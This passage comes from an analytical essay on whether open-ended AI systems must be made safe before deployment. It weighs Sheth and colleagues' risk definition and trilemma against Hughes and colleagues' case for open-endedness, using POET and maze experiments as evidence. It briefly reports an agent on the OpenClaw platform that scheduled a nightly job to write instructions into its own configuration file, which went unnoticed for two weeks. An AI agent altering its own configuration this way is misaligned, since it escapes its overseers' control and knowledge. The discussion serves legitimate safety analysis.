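They also want developers to record each agent's ancestry and to be able to revoke any variant. The checklist is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what AI systems want. But most of the useful systems in earlier sections have three or four of the properties, so a threshold that catches dangerous systems early would also catch much ordinary research.

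### Whether safety has to come first

Sheth and colleagues argue for solving the safety problems of open-ended systems before deploying them. Their central claim is that nobody can certify such a system once and for all. They define the risk of a product A, as judged at time t, as

R_t(A) = 𝔼[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm A would do and M_t is what the observer has learned so far. A is acceptably safe if this expected harm is at most some threshold ε. The difficulty is that one product can fall below the threshold while a later product from the same system exceeds it. They give the example of an agent on the OpenClaw platform that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

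This is a good argument for testing repeatedly, but it doesn't show that open-ended systems tend to become harmful. The novelty condition guarantees that some later products will be harder to predict, and an unpredictable product can be harmless, like an unfamiliar but legal move in Go. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the related claim about alignment with human values doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

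They are less clear about what should wait. In one passage they say that the risks must be addressed before further development, but in their reply to critics they say they do not want to constrain development broadly. The second position is easier to defend. It would allow free exploration in art and games, but slow exploration in robotics or drug discovery until oversight is good enough.

Hughes and colleagues give a reason not to wait too long, arguing that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended because people and societies accumulate knowledge through open-ended invention, and a system without that ability would not match them. Training on ever more human data is unlikely to be enough, since good data may run out. The system would eventually have to create its own explanations, test them against evidence and discard the ones that fail. They add that people will need open-ended discovery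 to manage the risks of such a system, much as societies keep inventing norms and institutions to govern their increasingly capable members.

The first part of this depends heavily on the definition of superhuman intelligence, which could include a machine that outperforms every person at a long but fixed list of tasks yet stops producing anything new. The second part matters more in practice. If open-ended search can find weaknesses in other AI systems, as Sheth and colleagues agree it can, then delaying it also delays some safety work.

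A designer can sometimes keep control without limiting discovery by letting the search run freely in a simulator and checking its results before anyone uses them. POET would have found the same courses and walkers even if nobody had ever built a real robot, so checking them before use would take time but wouldn't reduce what the search finds. This doesn't work for a system that gets new problems from outside, such as Taylor's stock-trading agents with internet access, because isolating the system would cut off those problems.

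### When a constraint helps

Sheth and colleagues believe that open-ended systems face a trilemma in which improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily worsens the third. Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its registry grew to over 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This one project combined fast growth with poor security, but that does not show that slower growth would have made it more secure, or that it could not have grown as fast with fewer vulnerabilities.

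The maze experiments are evidence against a strict trilemma. Novelty search rarely solved the hard maze after Lehman and Stanley removed two of its outer walls, so the constraint those walls imposed had been helping. Human selection also reduced the number of evaluations by steering the search away from dead ends. Hughes and colleagues similarly say that the rules of games limit the possibilities enough to make the search for new strategies manageable.

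A trade-off between control and discovery could be unavoidable only if a system already gets as much novelty as possible from its computation at a given level of safety. The systems in these experiments were far from that point, so a well-chosen constraint could increase both.

Constraints are hard to choose well. The maze's outer walls excluded empty space, whereas a ban on falling would have excluded the first attempts of every robot that later walked. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary of the position paper, accepts that tight constraints may limit the creativity that makes these systems valuable. Where running the search is harmless and takes few resources, a designer can compare the results with and without a constraint. Where the excluded region is dangerous, the designer cannot safely run the search without the constraint to find out what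 is lost by imposing it.
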